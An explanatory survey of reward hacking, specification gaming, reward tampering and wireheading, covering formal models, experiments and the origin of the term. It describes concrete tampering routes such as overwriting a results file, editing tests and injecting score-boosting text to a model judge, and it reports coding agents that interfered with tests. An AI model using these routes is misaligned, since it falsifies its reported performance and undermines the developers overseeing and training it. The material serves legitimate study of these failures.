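# Reward hacking and reward tampering: why graded objectives can be gamed

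## How a grader turns behaviour into a score

Reward hacking is the general term for an AI system getting a high score without achieving the outcome its designers wanted. Developers can seldom train a system on that outcome directly, so they train it on a score, which may come from a formula, a set of automatic tests, a second AI model or a person. Whatever produces the score is the grader, and the outcome the designers want is the target. The grader is meant to measure the target, but it has gaps and faults, and training fits the system to the grader.

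*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a report from the developers of the Qwen language models, describes reward hacking as the inevitable result of optimizing hard towards an imperfect objective. This claim doesn't cover perfect objectives, and what one would achieve depends on how the grader produces a score.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

The usual setting is reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores. The system is called the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called its policy. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible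 continuation of the text so far, including the results of any commands it has run.

A good move may pay off only much later, so a single reward is a poor guide to how well a policy does. Reinforcement learning therefore maximizes the return, which is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with a discount on later ones. For a policy $\pi$, the expected discounted return is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R_{t+1}\right]$$

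where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that might happen when the agent follows $\pi$, and the discount rate $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a delay of ten steps cuts the value of a reward to about a third.

The designers' target affects this formula only through $R$. If $R$ expressed the target exactly, it would be the true reward. The reward that a grader actually computes is a proxy reward. In chess the two can be the same, because the rules determine who has won. Most of the work that people now want from AI systems has no such rules for determining success.

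### The graders in use

The simplest grader is a written formula. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The formula based the reward on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent got the reward by flipping the red block over, which raised the bottom face, instead of stacking it.

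Formulas are still part of how coding agents, which are language models that edit and run software, are graded. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, scores its speed-up tasks as $r = c \cdot v$, where $c$ is 1 if the program's outputs are still correct, $v$ is 1 if the agent's speed-up beats that of a reference solution, and each is otherwise 0. Because the terms multiply, a fast program with wrong outputs scores 0. The benchmark checks correctness with automatic tests, which are short programs that run the agent's code on chosen inputs and check the results. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists speed, low cost and reproducibility among the advantages of such code-based graders, but warns that they can reject valid work that doesn't match the expected pattern.

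People can judge whether a summary of a news article is good, which no test suite can do, but they are too slow to score every sample that training produces. The common solution is a reward model, a grader that learns from human judgements to predict what people would prefer. In an early experiment, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), labelers picked the best of four text samples at a time. About 5,000 of these choices were enough to teach a model to write in a given style, while summarization took 60,000. More recently, developers have also used general-purpose language models as judges, which score work against a rubric, a list of criteria the developer writes in plain words. These judges can handle open-ended tasks, but Anthropic notes that their scores can vary between runs and need checking against those of human experts.

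Ordinary labelers in a hurry are less reliable graders than human experts, whose judgement is the usual standard. OpenAI told its labelers to penalize inaccurate summaries but gave them no instruction about copying. Copied sentences are quick to check, and the labelers came to favour them. After the model was trained on their choices, only 2.5% of the sentences in its summaries of one set of news articles were not already in the article. The labelers even preferred an article's first three sentences to summaries written by people, although the researchers thought the human-written summaries were better.

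The Qwen Team describes the choice of grader as a trade-off among cost at scale, faithfulness to what the user wants, and robustness against gaming. It considers tests cheap and fairly robust, but says they capture little of what the user wants. Language-model judges are cheap and faithful but easier to exploit, while expert review is faithful and robust but does not scale. These distinctions are rough, since the summarization labelers were human and their judgements were not especially faithful.

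### From a bug fix to a training update

Graders are easiest to study in coding, because every stage between the behaviour and the score can be inspected. Suppose a website's login page admits visitors who leave the password field empty. A developer gives a coding agent the program and a bug report. The target is a page that admits nobody without the right password. The grader is a suite of two tests. One submits an empty password, the other submits no password value, and each test passes if the page refuses entry.

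Developers produce tasks like this in bulk. The Qwen Team starts from past bug fixes on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its software separates each fix from the tests that came with it, restores the bug, and wraps the tests in a script that reports pass or fail. The team uses a task only if the script fails on the broken program and passes on the repaired one. This shows that the tests can tell those two programs apart, but not that they will correctly grade the agent's program, which will differ from both.

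If the only reward is an undiscounted 0 or 1 at the end, the expected return is the probability that the tests pass. Five links connect the agent's work to a change in the agent: the state of the program, the test output, the grading rule, the recorded score and the training update.

The grader normally checks only the files the agent leaves behind, which make up the state of the program. It ignores how the agent produced them and what the agent says it did. Anthropic points out that an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. But the score can still be wrong if the environment was already broken. *Train What You Deploy* (2026), an account of training a production coding model, reports that 6.9% of the tasks in one collection were invalid, and that 5.9% failed in their own starting state. In such an environment, the agent could repair the login page perfectly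 and still score 0.

Test results depend on which cases the tests cover. If the only two tests try an empty password and a missing one, an agent could pass with code that rejects both but accepts a single space. Real test suites have similar gaps. *CodeMidas* (2026), a study of training environments for coding agents, cites earlier work in which larger test suites exposed faulty programs that the original suites had passed. Tests can also be too strict. The Qwen Team found tasks whose tests checked behaviour unrelated to the instructions, or required a spelling mistake from the original program. In training, such errors reinforce the behaviour that produced faulty programs and count against good work.

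The grading rule then converts the output into a number. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal example, which saves the agent's code and the tests in a temporary folder and runs the tests. It returns 1.0 if the test program finishes within three seconds with an exit code of zero, and 0.0 otherwise. An exit code is an integer that a program returns when it finishes, and the score depends only on that integer and the time limit.

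A faulty grading rule can give good work a low score. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the rule marked "96.12" wrong when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After researchers fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, its score rose to 95%, though it is unclear how much of the rise came from the grading rule alone. Anthropic also describes some tasks from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, which asked agents to reach a stated score when the rule required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

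The score is then stored somewhere until the training program reads it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) makes this stored score visible in a simulated 3D world, where the reward is the distance between two blocks along one axis. The agent learns from whatever that distance is. If something knocks the movable block, the reading is wrong until the system next writes a value. If something knocks the base block, later readings are wrong too, because the system keeps placing the movable block relative to the base's original position. A score in a file on a disk is also stored physically, but it is much less conspicuous. If the file is wrong, the agent learns from the wrong score even if the tests and the scoring rule were right.

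Last comes the training update. In a basic policy gradient method, a standard form of reinforcement learning, it is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \tilde{R} \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and $\alpha$ for the step size. The gradient term is the direction to move $\theta$ to make action $a$ more likely in state $s$. The update multiplies this term by the score $\tilde{R}$, whether or not the score is corrupted. With scores of 0 and 1, passing attempts become more likely and failing ones have no direct effect. The login page itself is not part of the update. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) states formally that standard algorithms treat the corrupted feedback as the reward.

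OpenAI ran into a failure at this end of the chain in its 2019 experiments, when a coding error flipped the sign of the reward and training pushed the model towards whatever the grader scored lowest. The same error also flipped a penalty term that governs how far the model drifts from its original way of writing, so the text stayed fluent instead of turning into gibberish. The labelers had correctly followed instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when the run had finished.

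### Two problems, and why a perfect rule solves one

In the cases so far the fault lay with the designers or their equipment. An agent can also cause the fault itself, and this possibility divides the subject into two problems. The specification problem is to choose an objective that expresses the target. The tampering problem is to keep the agent from corrupting whatever measures that objective. (The corresponding failures go by the names specification gaming and reward tampering.)

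The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning leaves out tampering by assuming that the reward the agent observes always matches the true reward, whatever the agent does. Kumar and colleagues call this the secure feedback assumption. They drop it by adding a corruption function, which takes the correct feedback and the state of the world and returns the feedback the agent receives. They also assume that the true reward describes the task accurately, so a bad specification cannot explain why an agent scores well but does the task badly. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) draws a similar distinction between intended and observed rewards.

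In the login page example, the agent that blocks empty passwords but accepts a single space has exposed a specification problem. Nobody changed the tests, the rule was applied correctly, and the file holds the correct number. A third test would catch this particular cheat.

Suppose instead that the designers had a perfect grading rule, one that returns 1 exactly when the program it receives admits nobody without the right password. This would solve the specification problem, but the rule would still run on a computer, where some process has to give it a copy of the program and it has to write the score somewhere. An agent with access to the copying step could supply a sound program for grading and leave the broken one in service. An agent with access to the results file could write a 1 there. In both cases, the recorded score would be 1 even though the login page still let anyone in.

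Training would favour overwriting the file whenever that gave a higher expected score than an honest repair. Suppose an honest repair succeeds six times in ten, for an expected score of 0.6, while overwriting the file always works, for an expected score of 1. The update depends only on the recorded score, so it strengthens the overwriting. Uesato and colleagues analyse a simple version in which tampering adds a fixed amount to the feedback. A standard learner then maximizes the true approval plus the expected bonus, and if the bonus is large enough, the true approval hardly affects what the learner does.

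The single-space cheat still passes the two original tests if they run on a machine the agent cannot reach, because securing the grader does not make its tests more thorough.

Everitt and colleagues note that tampering can occur when the agent acts in the same environment that computes the reward. A chess program that can only make legal moves cannot alter the record of who won, but a coding agent can run commands and edit files, which may include its tests. The graders in *Multi-step SWE* therefore run in a separate container, a sealed-off software environment, on a copy of the agent's work, and the system in *Train What You Deploy* adds the tests for some of its tasks only after the agent has finished. Everitt and colleagues judged at the time that agents mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously, but by 2026 the Qwen Team was finding interference with tests and evaluation scripts when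 it reviewed coding agents' training runs.

Developers cannot isolate a human rater from the system being rated. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. It can raise them by being more useful, or by getting the user hooked on addictive games, which makes the user's wishes easier to predict and satisfy. Krakovna and colleagues write that "any task specification has a physical manifestation", and they count preferences in a human head as one such manifestation. They imagine a traffic system that could give its users good directions or nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach, and in that case they see no clear distinction between satisfying preferences and influencing them.

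## Why a score can come apart from what it measures

A login page that accepts a single space, an overwritten results file and a user hooked on addictive games are different failures, but one argument covers all of them. It has five premises:

1. A grader computes a number from its inputs.
2. Those inputs are effects of the target, not the target itself.
3. Some action open to the agent produces the same inputs without the target.
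4. The grader is itself a physical object, and actions can change it.
5. Optimization selects behaviour by the number.

If these conditions hold, optimization can select behaviour that scores well without achieving the target. The agent needs only one way to do this, either producing the inputs the grader rewards or changing the grader.

These premises are not enough, because a cheat can exist without giving the agent an advantage. In the login example, overwriting the results file gave an advantage only because honest repairs sometimes failed. If honest repairs had always succeeded, both approaches would have scored 1. So the argument also requires that the cheat scores higher than the honest work the agent can manage, or that the agent finds it earlier in training. This is more likely on hard tasks, where honest attempts often fail.

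### Inputs as evidence

The first premise is almost true by definition. Even when human raters only compare samples, a reward model turns their choices into numbers.

A test suite checks a program's outputs on a few cases, and a rater reads text on a screen. Neither has direct access to whether the login page is secure or the summary is true. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, build this difference into their definitions. The designers' utility function, which expresses how much they value an outcome, takes sequences of world states as input. The agent's utility function takes sequences of its own actions and percepts, where a percept is whatever reaches the agent at one step, usually an observation and a reward. Suppose a cleaning robot sprays a mouldy wall, and its camera images are identical whether the spray kills the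 mould or only bleaches it. The agent's function has to give both cases the same value, while the designers' function can rank one above the other.

This premise doesn't hold for some targets. In computer chess, the final position is both what the designers care about and what the grader receives. A program that accepts only a handful of possible inputs is similar, since tests can try every one. In both cases, the grader can read all the data that determines whether the target was met, which isn't true of most useful work.

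### Map and territory

Writers on AI have long argued over a philosophical form of the second premise. They disagree about whether an agent's goals are about its internal model of the world, which they call the map, or the world itself, which they call the territory.

One view is that an agent's goals refer to its model of the world rather than to the world itself. An agent can check a goal only by evaluating something inside itself, such as a function that returns "true" when its model contains enough paperclips (the stock example of an arbitrary goal). The function will return "true" if the world fills with paperclips, but also if the agent feeds its own sensors false data or rewrites the function. On this view, such tampering is a valid solution to the goal the designers actually built, not a malfunction, and they must do extra work to exclude it.

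The other side answers with a thought experiment set in the Game of Life, a simulated universe of square cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A computer inside this universe holds a complete description of the universe, including itself. It searches for a number whose output will cause the universe to fill with paperclips, then outputs that number and halts. Outputting one candidate number would send a moving pattern of cells into the computer and change its stored condition for success so that it came out true. The program rejects this number because it tests every candidate against the original condition, and changing the computer would not fill the universe with paperclips.

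Critics of the thought experiment reply that the machine is very narrow. It starts with a perfect description of its universe, takes in no new information and never modifies itself. Their opponents point out that a more capable agent's map can represent paperclips separately from the agent's beliefs about them, so a goal can refer to the paperclips themselves. But many different states of the world can produce the same map, and the agent cannot tell those states apart.

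The thought experiment seems to refute the claim that every goal is really about the agent's own memory. But it doesn't show how an agent that has to learn about its world would know that it had succeeded. The second premise is therefore true of the agent's evidence, but not of what its goals can refer to. Designers who give agents goals about the world try to use this distinction. In training, however, the score affects the agent whatever its goals refer to.

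### Getting the inputs without the target

The third premise fails when the agent has few options. If an agent can only submit one of two honest repairs, it cannot cheat, however poor the tests are. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates, with a correction, theorems on this subject that Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022. Under the restated theorems, any finite set of policies that meets a mild condition has some useful proxy that differs from the true reward and is still safe to optimize, while sufficiently rich sets of policies have none. Even when a safe proxy exists, the designers may not have found it. The argument therefore concerns agents with many options, such as a coding agent that can write any text and run any command.

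Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, claim that some distortion is unavoidable whenever a limited grader scores a complex task. They adapt a result from economics, published by Holmström and Milgrom in 1991, that workers with several duties shift their effort towards the ones their employer can measure. In the AI version, the quality of a piece of work has $N$ dimensions, such as accuracy and security, and the grader covers only $K$ of them. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among the dimensions, and each improves with effort at a diminishing rate. The designers give dimension $i$ the weight $w_i$. The agent behaves as if the weight were

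$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the grader covers } i \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

where $r_i$ is the grader's weight and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the grader drives the agent's behaviour instead of the designers' own objective. Dimensions outside the grader's coverage lose the most weight relative to what the designers want. The agent puts too little effort into them, and total quality falls short of the best that the budget allows.

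Suppose an agent splits one unit of effort between passing tests and making the code secure, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The designers weight both at 1, while the grader weights tests at 1 and ignores security. An even split gives the highest total quality, about 1.41. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the tests and reaches 1.34, a loss of 5%. With $\lambda = 0.9$, it puts 99% into the tests and reaches 1.09, a loss of 23%. The theorem guarantees some loss, but the loss can be small. The agent in this model only neglects unmeasured work and never forges anything.

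The proof needs more than the axioms Wang and Huang list. Their axiom about evaluation requires the grader to compress $N$ dimensions into fewer, but doesn't restrict how. A grader that returned the designers' own weighted total would satisfy the axiom, since the total is a single number, and an agent optimizing it would be pursuing the designers' objective exactly. The proof rules out such a grader by also assuming that some dimensions contribute nothing to the score. Many real graders do ignore some dimensions, but this doesn't follow from their being finite.

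Wang and Huang also argue that coverage gets worse as agents gain tools. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality (whether the agent used it correctly), and a fixed share of tool pairs each add another (whether the agent combined them correctly). If every pair matters, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. Two checks per tool would then cover 36% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 4% with 100. This assumes that each check covers one dimension, but a test of the finished product can catch mistakes in many combinations of tools at once, so real coverage probably falls more slowly.

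### Changing the grader

The first half of the fourth premise holds because every grader that anyone has built is a physical object. The second half holds only if the agent's actions can reach the grader. Kumar and colleagues treat the security of feedback as a matter of degree for any grader that is part of the agent's world. Uesato and colleagues assume that an agent can in principle tamper with any information its user sends, though a program that can only output chess moves has no practical way to do so.

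In some cases, an agent can also alter its own machinery. Standard models of reinforcement learning place the agent outside its environment, connected to it only by actions and percepts. Everitt and Hutter drop this separation. In their model, the agent's next policy depends on its current policy, its action and the state of the world, so an action can change the agent itself, including its reward function if that function runs on a machine the agent can alter. Wang and Huang conjecture that agents above some level of capability will switch from gaming an evaluation system to degrading it, but they support this with only a partial formal analysis.

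### Selection by the number

The fifth premise is true of reinforcement learning almost by construction, because the training update has no access to the target except through the recorded score. The premise's effect is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Everitt and Hutter use a common wording of the law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

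Their definition of misalignment helps explain why this happens. They replace the designers' utility function with its expected value given what the agent has done and observed, and put it and the agent's utility function on the same scale. Misalignment is the average gap between the two functions over the histories that the agent's own policy produces, so it depends on the policy as well as the grader. A grader can track the target closely on the behaviour developers used to check it and badly on the behaviour that training later produces, even though nobody has changed the grader.

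A small difference in score can be enough to draw an agent away from what the score is meant to measure. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) tested agents in a small simulated grid. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, and up to four other tiles were worth 0.9 and showed it correctly. The agents used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns to estimate the long-term value of each action in each state, in 100 runs of a million steps each. Even with four accurate tiles available, the average observed reward was 0.92 and the average true reward was 0.009, because the agent had settled on the false tile for an extra 0.1 of observed reward. The paper also cites an agent in a boat-racing game that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and lost every race, although circling scored only about 20% more than winning.

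### The corrupt reward model

Everitt and colleagues also turn the problem into a formal model. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task, with states $\mathcal{S}$, actions $\mathcal{A}$, possible rewards $\mathcal{R}$, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. A corrupt reward Markov decision process separates the true reward function $\dot{R}$ from what the agent observes by adding a corruption function $C$:

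$$\mu = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{R}, T, \dot{R}, C \rangle, \qquad \hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

Here $\hat{R}(s)$ is the reward the agent observes in state $s$. In the paper's running example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. $C$ turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged in states where the sensor works. The model represents a bug, a badly chosen formula and a hijacked sensor in the same way, so it covers both the specification problem and the tampering problem.

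This kind of corruption is harder to deal with than ordinary noise. Noise averages out if the agent visits a state often enough, but the shower gives the same false reading every time.

The paper measures performance by regret, which is how much less true reward a policy collects than the best policy for that world:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mu, \pi, s_0, t) = G_{\max} - G_{\pi}$$

Here $G_{\pi}$ is the expected total true reward that policy $\pi$ collects in world $\mu$ by time $t$, starting from state $s_0$, and $G_{\max}$ is the highest such total any policy could reach. The agent knows only that $\mu$ belongs to some class $\mathcal{M}$, so the relevant quantity is its worst-case regret, the largest regret it has in any world in $\mathcal{M}$.

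The main negative result is a "no free lunch" theorem. Let the possible rewards be evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and let $\mathcal{M}$ allow every true reward function and every corruption function. Then for any policy $\pi$, any starting state $s_0$ and any time $t$,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi, s_0, t) \geq \frac{1}{2} \max_{\check{\pi}} \mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \check{\pi}, s_0, t)$$

In words, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy there is.

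### Two states with the same reading

A small example shows where the factor of 1/2 comes from. An agent can be in state A or state B, and both show a reward of 1. In one possible world, A's reading is false, so A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. In the other, B's reading is false and the values are reversed. The agent sees the same readings in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it is in A with probability $p$, then in the world where A is worthless it collects $1-p$ per step instead of the possible 1, a regret of $p$. In the world where B is worthless, its regret is $1-p$. The larger of $p$ and $1-p$ is always at least 1/2, so no policy can guarantee a regret below 1/2. The worst policies, which always choose the same state, have a worst-case regret of 1, twice that bound.

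The general proof pairs up worlds in the same way. For every world with true reward $\dot{R}$, the class contains a mirror world with true reward $1 - \dot{R}$, and a corruption function that makes the observed rewards identical. If a policy collects $G$ over $t$ steps in the first world, it collects $t - G$ in the mirror world. Let $G_{\max}$ and $G_{\min}$ be the most and the least that any policy could collect in the first world. The policy's regret in the first world is $G_{\max} - G$. The best possible total in the mirror world is $t - G_{\min}$, so the policy's regret there is $G - G_{\min}$. The two regrets add up to $G_{\max} - G_{\min}$, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Applying this to the world with the widest spread between $G_{\max}$ and $G_{\min}$ gives the theorem.

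For the robot, this means that avoiding the shower is no safer than standing in it. If it bakes cakes instead, it may be in a world where the cake reward is false and the shower reward is correct. Everitt and colleagues find this unsurprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. They conclude that without assumptions no agent can outperform a random one, which is stronger than what they prove. The theorem bounds the worst case over all the worlds the agent might be in, but in any particular world one agent can do far better than another. The theorem shows that an agent can't learn the true reward from observed rewards alone without some assumption about how the two are related, which doesn't imply that every grader will be gamed.

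An agent can do badly even when false readings are rare. The same paper considers worlds with a limited number of corrupt states, where the agent can reach any state and stay there, and where true reward is plentiful. It compares an agent that maximizes observed reward with a more careful one, which treats observed reward only as evidence and maximizes the true reward it expects. In some classes of these worlds, both agents have a worst-case regret that approaches $1 - 1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, that is 0.9 out of a possible 1. The careful agent fails because, after exploring everything, it chooses the state that looks best, and that state is corrupt in some possible world with the same readings.

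### Evidence from outside the state

All of these agents learn about a state's reward only while they are in that state. Everitt and colleagues call such states self-observing. If the shower breaks the sensor, the robot's only information about the shower's reward comes from the broken sensor, and nothing contradicts it.

Suppose the agent with two states can also visit a third state, C, and get readings for both A and B there. The false reading comes from a fault in A or in B, but the sensors in C work. If the readings in C show that A is worth 0, the agent goes to B and stays there. Apart from the reward lost during the visit, its regret falls from at least 1/2 per step to zero, because the agent can now tell the two worlds apart.

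The paper generalizes this to what it calls decoupled reinforcement learning, in which the agent can observe the reward of one state from another. The agent can learn the entire true reward function in finite expected time if, for each state, it can observe the reward either from a state known to be safe, such as the developers' laboratory, or from more than $2q$ states, where $q$ is the largest number of states that might be corrupt. With that many observations, a majority vote always gives the right answer. If $q = 1$, two observations are enough when they agree, since they can't both be wrong, but settling a disagreement takes a third.

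In practice, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. The paper considers stories and careful human evaluations the most promising sources of information, because an agent can use them in many places to learn about many states. Watching what a person does is less reliable, because it mostly provides information about states the agent could soon reach. The paper constructs an example in which an agent misperceives a person's actions in one state, concludes that the person wants to be there, and never receives evidence to the contrary.

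Nearby states can sometimes provide outside evidence that a reward is false. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) studies false rewards that differ sharply from those around them. In its two small simulated environments, a standard learning algorithm collected an average observed reward of 73 but a true reward of only 48. An agent that looked for these spikes collected 64 on both measures, the best possible true reward. It needed about twice as much data as an agent that had access to the true reward from the start.

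Outside evidence works only if the error depends on where the agent is observing from and not on what it is observing. In their analysis of human approval, Uesato and colleagues similarly assume that the corruption doesn't depend on which action the agent asks about. This kind of assumption is reasonable for a sensor that fails only in the shower, but much less so for a mistaken judgement. The labelers who favoured copied sentences in OpenAI's summarization experiment would have favoured them wherever they worked, and a majority vote among labelers with the same habit would have confirmed the error.

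## Specification gaming, reward tampering and wireheading told apart

Labelers who favour copied sentences and a shower that short-circuits a robot's sensor both produce scores that are too high, and a corruption function represents both errors in the same way. But they need different repairs, because the labelers were working normally and needed better instructions, which would not have fixed the sensor. Researchers have several terms for such differences but disagree about what the terms cover.

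A formula helps to keep the cases apart. Let $s$ be the state of the world after the agent has acted. The recorded score is

$$r = W(R(O(s)))$$

where $O$ is the process that turns the state into evidence for the grader, $R$ is the rule that turns the evidence into a score, and $W$ is the process that writes the score down. For the login page, $O$ runs the two tests, $R$ returns 1 if both pass, and $W$ saves that number in a file.

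In specification gaming, the agent leaves $O$, $R$ and $W$ as the designers built them and finds a state that scores well without achieving the target. Reward tampering changes at least one of the three. Changing $O$ gives the rule false inputs, changing $R$ alters the rule, and changing $W$ alters the record.

Wireheading is the extreme form of tampering, in which $r$ no longer depends on the task. If the agent makes the results file always hold a 1, every login page scores 1. If the agent only adds 0.5 to whatever score the tests give, that is tampering but not wireheading, because fixing the page still raises the score.

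### Gaming the specification

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Krakovna had published a list of examples under that name by April 2018, and two years later the list had about 60.

Probably the best-known example of specification gaming is the boat in the game Coast Runners that circled a lagoon instead of racing, which Amodei and Clark described in 2016. The designers wanted the boat to finish quickly, but they also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course. This was a shaping reward, which is an intermediate reward meant to make a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged if they are potential-based, which means that each state has a fixed value and the agent receives the change in value as it moves. Without discounting,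 a boat that returned to its starting point would then receive no net shaping reward for the trip. The green blocks gave the reward again on every lap, so circling became the best policy.

In another case, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk exploited a flaw in the simulator's physics by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues still count this as specification gaming because they take "specification" to include the training environment. They argue that such a bug is a wrong assumption about the world, and that designers of real systems also make such assumptions, such as assuming that a city's traffic-routing software has no security holes.

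Whether a surprising solution counts as gaming depends on what the designers wanted. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that astonished human experts and helped it win. That move is not considered gaming, but Krakovna and colleagues put it on the same spectrum as the flipped Lego block, and say they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

### Tampering with the grader

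Everitt and colleagues, whose 2019 paper put "reward tampering" in its title, illustrate an altered rule with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The observed reward at time $t$ is

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

The designers want $\theta_{\text{diamond}} = 1$ and $\theta_{\text{rock}} = -1$, so one diamond and one rock together should score 0. But each parameter has its own tile in the grid, and its value switches between $-1$ and $1$ when the agent stands on that tile. An agent that sets both parameters to 1 scores 2 for the same diamond and rock. The best policy for a standard agent is to set both to 1 and then collect everything.

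In this example, the parameters start out wrong, rewarding rocks instead of diamonds, and a user in the grid corrects them if the agent passes by. Everitt and colleagues count it as tampering if the agent walks around the user, even though this leaves the parameters unchanged. By their definition, designers assume certain conditions will hold that make the implemented rule eventually match the intended one, and an agent tampers with the rule if it influences the rule by making one of those conditions fail. Walking around the user is tampering because it prevents the correction the designers assumed would happen.

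For false inputs, they imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. They define input tampering as changing the relationship between the task and the grader's observations beyond the range the designers intended. The definition includes this range because a robot also changes what its camera shows when it turns its head. In the most extreme version, the delusion box, an AI encloses itself and its grader so that it controls everything the grader observes.

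In some versions of Super Mario, a bug lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use this bug to set the score directly. Everitt and colleagues classify this as tampering with the reward function, because their category covers the reward program's output as well as its source code.

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) divides the chain more finely, listing six things an agent might corrupt: the reward signal, the reward function, the observations, the process that produces the observations, the agent's beliefs, and the process that updates the beliefs. An agent gains from corrupting something only if the reward depends on it. If the reward comes straight from the state of the world, faking observations doesn't increase it. If the reward depends on what the agent believes about the world,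 a cleaning robot gains nothing by blocking its view, but it might gain by editing the memory that holds its beliefs.

They tested four of these routes in simulated grids between 7 and 20 tiles wide. Each grid had an ordinary source of reward and a blue tile that corrupted one link of the chain. In the version that replaced the reward signal, stepping on the blue tile raised the reward to about $10^{16}$. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went there, while weaker planners sometimes didn't. The agents knew the layout of the grid from the start, except for the location of the ordinary reward, so the experiments show that a reward-maximizing planner will use a shortcut it already knows about, which is easier than discovering one.

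### When the grader is a person or a model

The same formula applies to a human rater. $O$ is what the rater sees, $R$ is the rater's judgement, and $W$ is the score the rater reports.

Flattery usually leaves all of them unchanged. If raters already like answers that agree with them, a model can score well by agreeing, and a reward model trained on their choices will reward agreement. This is specification gaming, because the flaw was there before the agent exploited it. If the agent instead changes what its user wants, as in the example of the assistant and the addictive games, it alters the rule. If it uses a threat to make a rater report a high score for work the rater still knows is bad, it alters the record.

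Cases where an agent produces misleading evidence are harder to classify. In a 2017 experiment, people judged from video whether a simulated robot hand was grasping an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand appeared to be grasping it. Krakovna and colleagues list this as specification gaming. It also fits Everitt and colleagues' definition of input tampering, because the hand's position broke the usual connection between what the video showed and whether the hand was holding the object. The camera worked perfectly, but that doesn't rule out tampering under their definition. They point out that putting a picture in front of a camera is intuitively tampering, even though the camera still shows whatever is in front of it.

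Cases involving language-model judges can also be hard to classify. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an essay on how the term is used for language models, describes a model that adds "this response deserves a high score" to its answer because it knows another model will grade it. This is gaming because the judge itself does not change and the sentence is part of the answer it is supposed to read. But if the judge treats the sentence as an instruction, it grades that answer by a different rule from the one its developers wrote, and the case for calling this tampering is about as good.

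### Rats, electrodes and the word "wirehead"

The term "wireheading" comes from science fiction that drew on neuroscience. In 1953 the psychologist James Olds gave a rat brief electric shocks through an electrode in its brain and noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last one, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999). Nobody definitively verified where the electrode's tip was, but X-ray images suggested a spot in or near the septal area, towards the front of the brain, according to a later review, *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*. Olds and Milner (1954) published the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*.

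In the experiments that followed, rats could shock their own brains by stepping on a pedal, and they received no other reward for it. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that rats pressed a pedal that did nothing about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal delivered a rewarding shock, they pressed it at least 200 times an hour, and up to 7,000 times with the electrode in some places. Well-fed rats would cross a grid that shocked their feet to reach the pedal, and they put up with much more pain than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would endure for a meal. Olds thought the current excited cells that normally respond to rewards such as food, which would mean the rats were getting the signal without the food.

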